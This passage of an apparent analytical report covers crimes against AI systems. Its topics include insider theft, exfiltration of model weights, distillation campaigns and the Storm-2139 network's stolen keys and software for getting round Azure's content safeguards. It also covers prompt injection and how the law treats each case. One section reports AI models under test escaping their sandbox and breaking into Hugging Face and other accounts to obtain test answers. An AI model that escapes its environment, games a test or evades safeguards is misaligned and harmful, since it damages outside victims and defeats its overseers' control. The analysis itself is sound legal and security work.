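These are one party's claims in a civil lawsuit. Reese and colleagues cite the case as an example of an insider threat but acknowledge that little information is available. Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*, reported that a week after news of the lawsuit broke, a paper on image generation that Tian had co-written at ByteDance won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The award shows that a junior employee can do important work and have the access that goes with it, but it has no bearing on whether the claims are true.

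If the allegation is true, the motive was a grievance and the damage was lost time and computing power, with nothing stolen or sold. This kind of sabotage is hard to recognise because training runs also fail for reasons such as bugs and faulty machines. A saboteur who makes a run slightly worse may be harder to catch than one who makes it crash.

### The engineer who copied Google's plans

The evidence is much stronger in the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of them work together, and the network cards that connect them. During this period, Ding discussed becoming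 chief technology officer of one Chinese company and started another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google had software to stop employees from sending out confidential files. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports prosecutors' claim that Ding got around it by copying text into the Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. Three days after Ding resigned in December 2023, Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese firm at an investor conference in Beijing. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reports that security footage then showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at work in the United States. Google locked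 his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads, more than a year and a half after they had started.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Department of Justice called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. But in August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were connected with the government.

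The trade-secret convictions stood. Each carried a maximum of ten years in prison, but on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

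Ding's case is borderline under the definition in the first section, because he took plans for the computers that train and run AI models, and the Department of Justice's account of what he stole does not mention model weights. The plans could help a competitor build a similar data centre, but that would take years and a great deal of money, whereas stolen weights would be useful as soon as the thief had enough processors to run them.

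### Stealing the weights

Weights are much harder to smuggle out than 2,000 pages of notes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, copying it would take

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

and if the owner limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, it would take more than nine days. A limit like this is practical on machines that send out only text, since an answer is tiny compared with the weights. An insider could still carry the weights out on a disk, so the owner also has to control who can read them.

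An outsider might do better to attack a company that hosts other people's models. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz got into private models on Hugging Face and customers' private AI files on a platform run by the software company SAP. In both cases, the barriers between customers were too weak. The researchers were looking for flaws to report, but a criminal could have copied or altered the models.

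A criminal who stole the weights of a leading model would have trouble selling them, because few buyers could run such a model and each could pass on copies. Extortion would be a better business, since the thief could threaten to publish the weights and wouldn't need a buyer. Ransomware gangs already threaten to publish stolen customer records.

None of the cases discussed here is a publicly confirmed criminal theft of a leading developer's most advanced weights. Google has reported that thieves took organisations' own models, but these could be much smaller models that companies had adapted for their own use. The Russian-speaking gang in Anthropic's report tried and failed to get access to an unreleased Claude model. A developer might not announce that its weights had been stolen, so the absence of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened.

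### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation avoids the problem of smuggling out a terabyte. The copied model is called the teacher, and the one trained on its answers is the student. In its simplest form, the training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(teacher's answer | prompt)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each answer. The student doesn't end up with the teacher's weights, and it learns only what the prompts brought out. The copier therefore needs a large number of prompts aimed at the most valuable abilities. A second method uses the teacher as an examiner. The student writes the answers, the teacher grades them, and the grades become rewards in the student's training.

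In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, it widened the accusation to seven Chinese developers. It attributed 151 million exchanges to one campaign by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises an article from The Hacker News.

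| Accused company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities targeted | Accusation published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | reasoning and grading answers | February |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | using tools, coding and computer vision | February |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | coding and directing other tools | February |
| Alibaba | 151 million | step-by-step reasoning | September |

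The February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because many accounts sent similar prompts about the same narrow abilities, and some shared payment methods and were active at the same times. The company traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic hasn't published the underlying data, so outsiders can't check the attribution, though it says other companies saw some of the same activity.

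Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers accessed it through resellers such as transfer stations. One reseller network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. If a reseller secretly supplies a cheaper model, the developers end up training their own model on that model's outputs instead of Claude's.

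A rough estimate suggests that the restrictions mattered more than the price. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (an invented figure) at GPT-5's official price of $10 per million, the answers would have cost

16,000,000 × 2,000 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $320,000

and Alibaba's 151 million would have cost about $3 million. Long inputs could multiply these sums, but they would still be small for a company developing its own large models. ClawBeat's summary mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, so some of the traffic probably cost the distillers even less and left other people with the bill.

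The US government made similar accusations on 8 September. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy. This claim goes much further than saying the companies used distillation, and counts of exchanges can't establish it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

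China's commerce ministry replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US. The spokesperson was speaking for the government, not the companies. The reply combined two defences, since calling the accusations groundless suggests that the campaigns didn't happen, while saying that developers everywhere use distillation suggests that they did and were acceptable. The exchange took place shortly before planned talks between the two countries (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026), so both governments had reasons to sound firm.

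### Theft, breach of contract or fair competition

Both sides agree that distillation can be legitimate. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and the US agencies call the technique useful. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins.

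Breach of contract is the easiest claim to support. Anthropic says that the campaigns violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, and the agencies accuse the companies of breaching terms of use. But breaking a website's terms is generally not a crime in itself. A developer might also struggle to enforce the contract when the named customer is a reseller or an invented person.

Distillation isn't theft, because the developer still has its model and sent the answers to someone who was often paying for them. Those who call it theft can point out that a competitor uses deception to get much of an ability for a small fraction of what the developer spent on it. Anthropic adds that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse, such as help with biological weapons, which is a reason to worry about distillation.

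Trade-secret law might fit some of the campaigns better. Several tried to make Claude write out the reasoning behind its answers or to reconstruct reasoning that the developer may deliberately withhold. Tricking a model into revealing withheld material looks more like taking a secret than collecting answers that the company gives to any customer, though a court would still have to decide whether a model's reasoning qualifies as a trade secret.

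The argument that this is fair competition is that companies have always studied their competitors' products. Anthropic's critics could add that companies in China needed false accounts because Anthropic refused to sell to them. That may explain the false names, but it doesn't excuse using a stolen card or a stranger's API key, which harms someone outside the dispute. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the accused companies and uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

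Under the rule in the first section, the stolen keys count as crimes against an AI system, however a court might classify distillation. The stolen cards are ordinary payment fraud. Exchanges that someone paid for through a false account are harder to classify, and treating them all as crimes would add many millions of offences to the total based on a disputed legal theory. A count of the exchanges that ran on stolen keys would be more useful, but Anthropic's February figures don't separate them.

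## Who the offenders are and how the law reaches them

The Chinese companies accused of distillation operate under their own names, so anyone who wants to sue can identify them. Investigators know most other attackers of AI systems only by an alias, a wallet address or a security company's label. The table sorts offenders by how they gain from an attack, and one person can fit several rows. For instance, the French-speaking political hacker in Anthropic's report stole keys and used them for activism.

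| Offender | Part of the AI system attacked | How the offender gains | Skill needed | How firm the attribution is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access resellers | paid accounts and API keys | subscriptions and fees for model use | low, because the software is free | mostly aliases, with a few real names in a civil suit |
| Credential thieves and brokers | developers' computers, shared packages, gateways | selling keys and logins | low for finding exposed keys, high for poisoning a package | group labels such as TeamPCP and UNC6993, rarely people |
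| Cryptocurrency miners | processors of exposed servers and clusters | coins mined at the owner's expense | low | weak, often just a wallet |
| Extortion groups | company data within reach of AI keys and gateways | ransom payments | moderate, less if they buy access | gangs name themselves but exaggerate |
| Identity fraudsters | face and document checks | accounts in other people's names | low with ready-made tools | weak, since the bank sees a false identity |
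| Insiders | training code, plans, possibly weights | a new career or business, or revenge | ordinary job skills and a valid login | strong, with a named person and access records |
| Commercial rivals | the model's answers | cheaper development of their own model | low for collecting answers, high for using them | disputed, because the accusers hold the evidence |
| State-linked groups | hijacked servers, accounts, unreleased research | intelligence, and AI use that no provider monitors | moderate to high | fairly confident claims, but little published evidence |
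| Activists | web pages that models read, keys, training data | disruption or publicity | low | mixed, from identifiable website owners to unknown hackers |

The last two columns are judgements based on published cases, and some rows rely on very few. Attribution is most reliable for insiders, because the employer knows the person's name and can check which files they opened. It is least reliable for miners and identity fraudsters, who may be far more numerous. Insiders will therefore probably make up a larger share of those convicted than of those who attack AI systems.

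### How offenders supply each other

An extortion group that can't break into an AI gateway can pay someone who already has. Criminals were selling access to hacked systems long before language models existed. In a case unrelated to AI, the Justice Department (2026) announced a prison sentence for Volkov, a Russian who hacked US companies and helped major cybercrime groups. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of operations by its Digital Crimes Unit, gives other examples. A group in Vietnam created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, and the extortion gang Octo Tempest relied on accounts from that group. Another group, Fox Tempest, abused the digital signatures that verify software, which helped ransomware get past security checks.

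Stolen AI credentials fit easily into this market because one credential can have several uses. A single cloud credential might let a thief call AI models, start new machines and read a company's storage. A reseller would want it for the models, a cryptocurrency miner for the machines and an extortion group for the data. The thief can sell copies to all three. A partnership like the one TeamPCP announced with Vect covers only one of these uses.

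The buyers can interfere with each other, however. A reseller who runs up $125,000 an hour, or a miner who keeps every processor busy, is likely to alert the owner, who then cancels the credential for everyone. An extortion group that needs several quiet days to search for valuable files is therefore likely to pay extra for exclusive access, or create its own credentials before the noisier buyers arrive. If sellers do offer exclusivity, a huge AI bill may come only in the last stage of a break-in.

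The same intruder may do several of these jobs. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways, that involved both credential theft and cryptocurrency mining. Mining brings in a little money immediately, while the credentials may take time to sell.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate images that its rules prohibit. In December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. By February 2025 it had identified several members of the network, which it calls Storm-2139, and had asked to name four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

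Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software, and providers adapted it and supplied it to users, often at several levels of service and price. The roles overlap. Microsoft's diagram places the Iranian defendant among the providers, but Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) links the same person to the source code of one of the main programs.

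That program gave users a simple page where they could describe the image they wanted. A reverse proxy like the one Sysdig found then passed the request to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service with a stolen key, so users didn't need an Azure account or any programming skill.

The network allegedly offered a way around Microsoft's safeguards as well as free computing. Azure sometimes rewrites a prompt to make it safer, and the software was meant to prevent this. It also showed users when Azure had rejected a prompt, so they could learn which wording got through, and it could replace the hidden data that identified an image as AI-made. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. If the allegations are true, using the stolen keys was a crime against an AI system, and making the images was a misuse of AI against the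 people they showed.

The complaint also lists seven users. It accuses four of making degrading images of celebrities. It says the other three gained unlawful access without appearing to break the content rules, so they apparently wanted access rather than a way around the safeguards.

These are one party's allegations, and Microsoft's two accounts, both dated 27 February 2025, differ on how the group got the keys. In its public announcement, Microsoft says the group collected exposed keys from public sources. In its complaint, it says it doesn't know exactly how the defendants got all the keys, though it sees a pattern of systematic theft. The complaint is probably more reliable, because a company has to be able to defend what it tells a court. The sender of an email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one proxy had more than 3,500 users and that its operators lied about the source of the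 keys, saying they were donated. The sender may have been a member of the group or a rival trying to shift the blame, so the user count is weak evidence. The claim about donations matters more, because users who believed the keys were donated might not have known that their access was unauthorised.

Microsoft had to explain why a court in Virginia should judge people in Iran and Vietnam. It argued in part that the network had used web addresses ending in ".org" and ".net", and that the organisations managing those endings are based in Virginia. The images also passed through an Amazon server there. Microsoft brought claims for computer misuse, racketeering, evading copyright protection and misusing trademarks, plus two under state law. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the case under "Trademark", so a researcher who counted computer-crime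 lawsuits by category would miss it.

The main result so far is Microsoft's takeover of a website central to the operation. A judge authorised the takeover while all the defendants were still anonymous, which shows the advantage of a civil case. When the court papers became public in January 2025, the operation's members speculated about each other's identities, blamed each other and posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft describes this as a powerful deterrent. It may have deterred those members, but the thefts Google investigated in 2026 show that the trade continued.

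In February 2025 Microsoft was also preparing to refer the Storm-2139 case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. It had found two members in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. As of July 2026, Microsoft's list of operations showed no arrests in this case, but it showed arrests or sentences in two others. An investigation could still be under way.

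### Which offences apply

Using a stolen API key fits existing law well. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert for the law firm Ballard Spahr, add that it also covers access with intent to defraud and sending code that intentionally causes damage. Microsoft's civil claim required losses of at least $5,000 within a year. At the spending rate in Google's largest case, a thief would pass that threshold in

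$5,000 ÷ $125,000 an hour = 0.04 hours ≈ 2.4 minutes

so the minimum is unlikely to protect many thieves.

The British equivalent is the Computer Misuse Act 1990, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains. People commit an offence under section 1 if they make a computer perform a function to access a program or data, knowing that they have no authority to do so. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about whether the act will do so. Someone who uses a hijacked server so heavily that its owner can't use it might break both sections.

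A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access without permission, but only if the intruder gets past a security measure and the case is more than minor. An Ollama server without a password has no such measure, so using one may be legal in a country whose law goes no further than the directive requires. The same use could be an offence in Britain if the user knew the owner hadn't agreed to it. Microsoft stresses in its complaint that its AI computers are not open to every internet user and that customers have to identify themselves, an argument the owner of an exposed server couldn't make.

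A fraudster who fools a bank's face check deceives a machine, but older fraud laws were often written with a human victim in mind. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 removes this difficulty by covering false statements submitted to a machine. Extortion is simpler because the crime lies in the threat, whether a gang threatens to publish customer records or a model's weights.

Trade-secret law varies more. The United States has a federal crime of trade-secret theft, which prosecutors used against the Google engineer Linwei Ding. Britain has no general equivalent, though its National Security Act 2023 punishes some thefts of trade secrets that benefit a foreign power. A 2016 EU directive provides civil remedies and leaves criminal penalties to member states. If a rival company hacked into a British developer and copied its weights, prosecutors would probably charge the hacking rather than the copying.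 An employee who was allowed to read the weights and passed them to a competitor with no links to a foreign power would be harder to prosecute.

Data poisoning may not involve a break-in. An attacker doesn't need anyone's permission to publish 250 misleading pages on their own website or to buy an expired domain. If a developer later collected the pages and trained a model on them, the prosecutor would have to show that this was an unauthorised act by the attacker against the developer's computers.

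### Why prompt injection fits badly

Prompt injection raises the same difficulty and is more common. An attacker can get a password by planting text in a public problem report that leads a company's AI assistant to open the password file. The attacker never logs in to the company's system, and the assistant has the company's permission to open the file.

PYMNTS notes that recent precedent has narrowed the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to access data don't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose. A defence lawyer could argue from this that a company that puts an assistant online invites people to send it messages, and that the company decides what the assistant may reveal. METR's attacker, for example, got a key by asking for it. Cline said that its assistant in effect gave every GitHub user control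 of a machine, which a defendant could describe as permission.

The reply is that permission to file a problem report does not extend to stealing passwords. On this view, the assistant is only the attacker's tool, and a careless owner hasn't consented to the theft. That seems the better argument when the attacker hides the instruction or lies about who wrote it. It is weaker when somebody asks an open question and the assistant discloses a secret they didn't ask for.

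British law may handle the first situation more easily. Section 1 requires that the person caused a computer to perform a function, which they can do without logging in, so planting an instruction for someone else's assistant could meet this requirement. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the person intended to gain access to data and knew they had no right to it.

Theft of money through an AI agent may fit fraud law better than hacking law. A 2019 EU directive covers people who cause an unlawful transfer of money or virtual currency by entering computer data "without right", whether or not they deceive a human. The thief who emptied Grok's wallet caused such a transfer by posting a message on X, a public site, so the dispute would be over whether the right to post there covers that message.

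Courts could solve the problem by reading unauthorised access very broadly, but that might also cover a researcher who tests an assistant for data leaks so they can warn its owner, or a website owner who plants nonsense to keep AI companies away. A narrower rule could depend on what the injection was meant to do. It would cover instructions to steal secrets, delete files or move money, but usually not attempts to make a model write gibberish.

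### Why prosecutions are few

Ding's conviction is the best-documented criminal judgment about AI technology in the cases described above. He was an employee, and Google's records contained his name and network history. Key thieves and resellers are harder to prosecute. The four people Microsoft named appear to live in four different jurisdictions, and an American court order has little practical force in Iran. If a transfer station used a stolen key for hundreds of customers, investigators also have to show who knew it was stolen. A developer who paid a reseller through an ordinary payment app may have thought the service was legitimate.

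Local police can sometimes reach people whom American prosecutors can't. According to Microsoft's list, a court in Egypt sentenced members of a group selling phishing kits to two to three years in prison in February 2026. In December 2025, investigations with international partners led to arrests in Nigeria connected with RaccoonO365, another phishing service, which had started to offer an AI-powered product. Neither case is a crime against AI systems, because both services attacked people's accounts, but their operators lived in the kinds of places where resellers also work.

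The Egyptian sentences came 15 months after Microsoft obtained an order to seize the group's domains. Many of the largest known thefts of model access happened in 2026, so a similar delay would put any convictions for them in 2027 or later.

Prosecutions may also be more common than they appear. None of the main statutes above creates a separate offence of attacking an AI system, so a conviction for using stolen API keys would probably be recorded as computer misuse or fraud, and a search for "AI" in a list of charges would miss it. Other cases may go unrecorded because victims treat the loss as a billing dispute and never call the police.

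US government priorities favour AI-enabled crime over crime against AI systems. According to Cohen and colleagues, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 tells the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases in which the offender uses AI to break into or damage a computer. The plain wording doesn't cover someone who steals access keys without using AI, even if the victim's bill reaches $1 million.

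### Attackers without a criminal motive

Some attackers aren't criminals in the usual sense. A government hacker's work may be legal at home but illegal in the victim's country. Arrest is unlikely unless the hacker travels, so governments often respond with sanctions, and companies try to take away the hacker's tools. Microsoft obtained a court order to seize 66 domains from Star Blizzard, a Russian state-affiliated group, much as it did with ordinary fraudsters. Other attackers are security researchers. Those at Wiz reached private models on Hugging Face as a thief would have, but reported the flaw.

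On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* described an intrusion into the company's internal systems that an AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. The company's logs recorded more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the models it hosts for the public. It didn't know who was responsible, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

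Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that the models were narrowly focused on solving the test. In an update, it added that they had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the same incident.

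OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them.

The victim was forgiving. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He also said that the company would not take legal action, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Others were less satisfied:

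- The FBI declined to comment in July, as Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*
- Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had broken consumer-protection law, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.
- Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, has the details).
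- A lawsuit asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says that the suit has no merit, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

### Can there be a crime if nobody meant it?

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that what the models did would have been a crime if a person had done it knowingly. A commentator quoted by the broadcaster KQED thought such a person could eventually expect an indictment or sanctions. But criminal law usually requires a person with a guilty state of mind. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, and AI has no intent in the conventional legal sense. OpenAI's position, as HSF Kramer summarises it, is that it neither instructed nor foresaw the attack.

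Cohen and colleagues argue that prosecutors could rely on recklessness instead. A company that turns off a capable model's safeguards and leaves some connection to outside networks is arguably ignoring an obvious risk. But the provision they cite applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage, so prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

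Their two precedents don't remove this difficulty, because both defendants meant their software to reach other people's machines, while OpenAI says it meant its models to stay inside the test. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers without further instructions from him. In a 2021 civil case, a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that allegedly damaged a car's system.

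HSF Kramer reads the British law in a similar way. Under the Computer Misuse Act, doing an act includes causing one, which could cover a person who sends an agent to attack somebody. But the Act's recklessness rule concerns the harm from an act the person knowingly commits, so it probably doesn't apply if the person had no idea the agent would attack. Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, therefore sees a possible gap and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious harm should be an offence. Such an offence would need a clear standard of care, or it might discourage tests of what a model can do.

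Published accounts conflict on what OpenAI's staff knew during the attack. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, while HSF Kramer writes that the company became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. Both could be true if the team noticed the activity but didn't connect it with Hugging Face until later. What staff knew could matter because the case for intent would be much stronger if somebody had recognised an attack in progress and let it continue, though neither account suggests that anyone did.

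Compensation doesn't depend on criminal intent in the same way. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by eNCA, says that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law currently treats an agent very differently. A victim could still argue that OpenAI was negligent in how it designed or supervised the test. HSF Kramer says that nobody has tested whether courts will hold a company responsible for an agent's wrongdoing as they do for an employee's.

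The case also exposes a weakness in any count of crimes against AI systems. The target fits the definition reasonably well, because the intruder attacked a platform that stores models and datasets and got in through the system that processes those datasets. But what looked on 16 July like a crime by an unknown gang looked by 21 July like a test that had gone badly wrong, even though Hugging Face's logs were the same and it still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

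It makes sense to record the attack first in such incidents and the intent separately, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. Counting every incident as a crime would mix accidents with theft, while leaving them all out would hide attacks that harm their victims just as much and would require victims to know the attacker's intentions. With separate records, the Hugging Face intrusion would count as an attack on an AI system but not as a crime, unless a court finds that someone at OpenAI had the necessary intent.

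European reporting rules already work much like this. HSF Kramer points out that a personal data breach includes accidental access, and that an organisation normally has 72 hours to report one, whether a person, a program or an accident caused it. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and neither duty depends on proof of motive.

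Intent will become harder to judge as criminals give agents more freedom. A gang could tell an agent to make money, give it hacking tools and avoid asking what it does. If the agent then steals API keys, the gang could claim, as OpenAI does, that it never ordered the theft. Prosecutors would have to look at circumstances such as which tools the gang supplied, whether it had seen the agent steal before and whether it kept the proceeds. OpenAI told the public and the victim once it had traced the attack to its models, and a gang using the same defence would have to explain why it hadn't disclosed the theft.

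## How well the rise is measured

Police forces, security companies and researchers publish many figures on crime that involves AI, and most are going up. But very few compare the same thing in different years, and the most widely repeated figure probably doesn't measure what is claimed in its headline.

### What INTERPOL's 55% means

In August 2026, INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". Muncaster (2026) repeated the claim a day later in the Infosecurity Magazine article *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*.

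The 55% figure comes from a survey for INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), which 36 of 49 African member countries answered. INTERPOL asked how often they saw cybercrime cases that used AI, with the options frequently, occasionally, rarely, never and not sure. The 55% is the sum of 8% for "frequently" and 47% for "occasionally". INTERPOL describes these as percentages of cases, but they are probably percentages of countries, because a single case can't use AI occasionally and the figures match 3 and 17 of the 36 countries.

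This changes the meaning a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI played a part in 5% of cases in the 17 "occasional" countries, 40% in the three "frequent" ones and none elsewhere. If every country had the same number of cases, the true share would be

(17 × 5% + 3 × 40%) ÷ 36 ≈ 5.7%

or about a tenth of the headline figure. The countries' answers may also be unreliable. INTERPOL reports that most frontline officers and investigators have no training in recognising AI-generated content, and that only 22% of digital forensic units have a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. They could have missed many cases. INTERPOL calls the 55% a dramatic increase but gives no earlier figure to compare it with.

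### Losses that doubled because of one fraud

According to the same report, cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. INTERPOL attributes the increase in victims mainly to AI-facilitated scams, stolen credentials and automated deception.

INTERPOL's footnote for the losses cites Microsoft. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) credits the World Economic Forum, and the figures seem to trace back to INTERPOL itself. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) describes Operation Serengeti, a two-month police effort that identified more than 35,000 victims and nearly $193 million in losses. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) reports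 that a second operation the following summer arrested suspects who had targeted nearly 88,000 victims. The website Breached Company gives the second operation's totals as 87,858 victims and $485 million.

The figures match so closely that the "rise" almost certainly compares two police operations. A single investment fraud in Zambia accounted for 65,000 of the victims in the second operation and an estimated $300 million of the losses. Without it, the 2025 totals would be

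$485 million − $300 million = $185 million
87,858 − 65,000 ≈ 23,000 victims

and both are lower than in 2024. INTERPOL's description of the Zambian fraud mentions heavy advertising and a series of apps, but not AI. Neither operation was meant to measure all cybercrime in Africa, which INTERPOL elsewhere estimates caused at least $5 billion in direct damage in 2025.

OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026), an entry in a collection of AI incidents, then combined the two statistics by linking the $484 million to AI-related crime. The entry also records news of INTERPOL's report as an AI incident, so anyone who counts the collection's entries will count a statistic about crimes as if it were another crime.

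### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's figures are easier to interpret. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that "contained references to" AI, with reported losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the total number of complaints as 1,008,597, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives total losses of $20.877 billion. The shares are therefore

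22,364 ÷ 1,008,597 ≈ 2.2% of complaints
$893 million ÷ $20,877 million ≈ 4.3% of losses

INTERPOL's headline figure for Africa is 25 times the FBI's share of complaints. Differences in method probably explain more of the gap than any difference between African and American criminals.

The FBI's method can miss cases, because a victim often can't tell whether AI wrote a message or cloned a voice. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks the count may be too low. But the method can also include cases where the offender didn't use AI. Sophos describes a British victim who lost hundreds of thousands of pounds to a fake "AI-powered" investment platform. A different person apparently operated each character in the scam's group chats. An American victim of the same scam would naturally mention AI in a complaint. So would the owner of a stolen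 API key, so a total meant for AI-enabled crime could include crimes against AI systems.

No earlier figure exists for comparison, because the FBI had never before included a section on AI in the report's 25-year history. Total complaints rose 17% from 2024, so complaints that mention AI would probably have increased even if their share had stayed the same.

Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), an assessment of organised crime online, names AI in its subtitle, along with encryption and proxies, as expanding cybercrime. Riehle's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), a summary with the same title, says the assessment covers developments in 2025. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Europol found that fraud had become the fastest-growing area of organised crime. However, fraud could grow quickly with or without AI.

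### Why investigators can't easily see AI

In May 2026 Sophos found an attacker running about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network. The agents wrote and tested malware, producing nearly 80 modules, and the attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data. Sophos could prove the use of AI only because its analysts could examine the machine that held the development system. They found no evidence of AI in the malware itself, so a victim who saw only the malware would have had no reason to report an AI-enabled crime.

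Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can show. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how fast the attacks are increasing. If analysts find twice as many next year, attackers may have used AI more often or been more careless, or the analysts may have looked harder.

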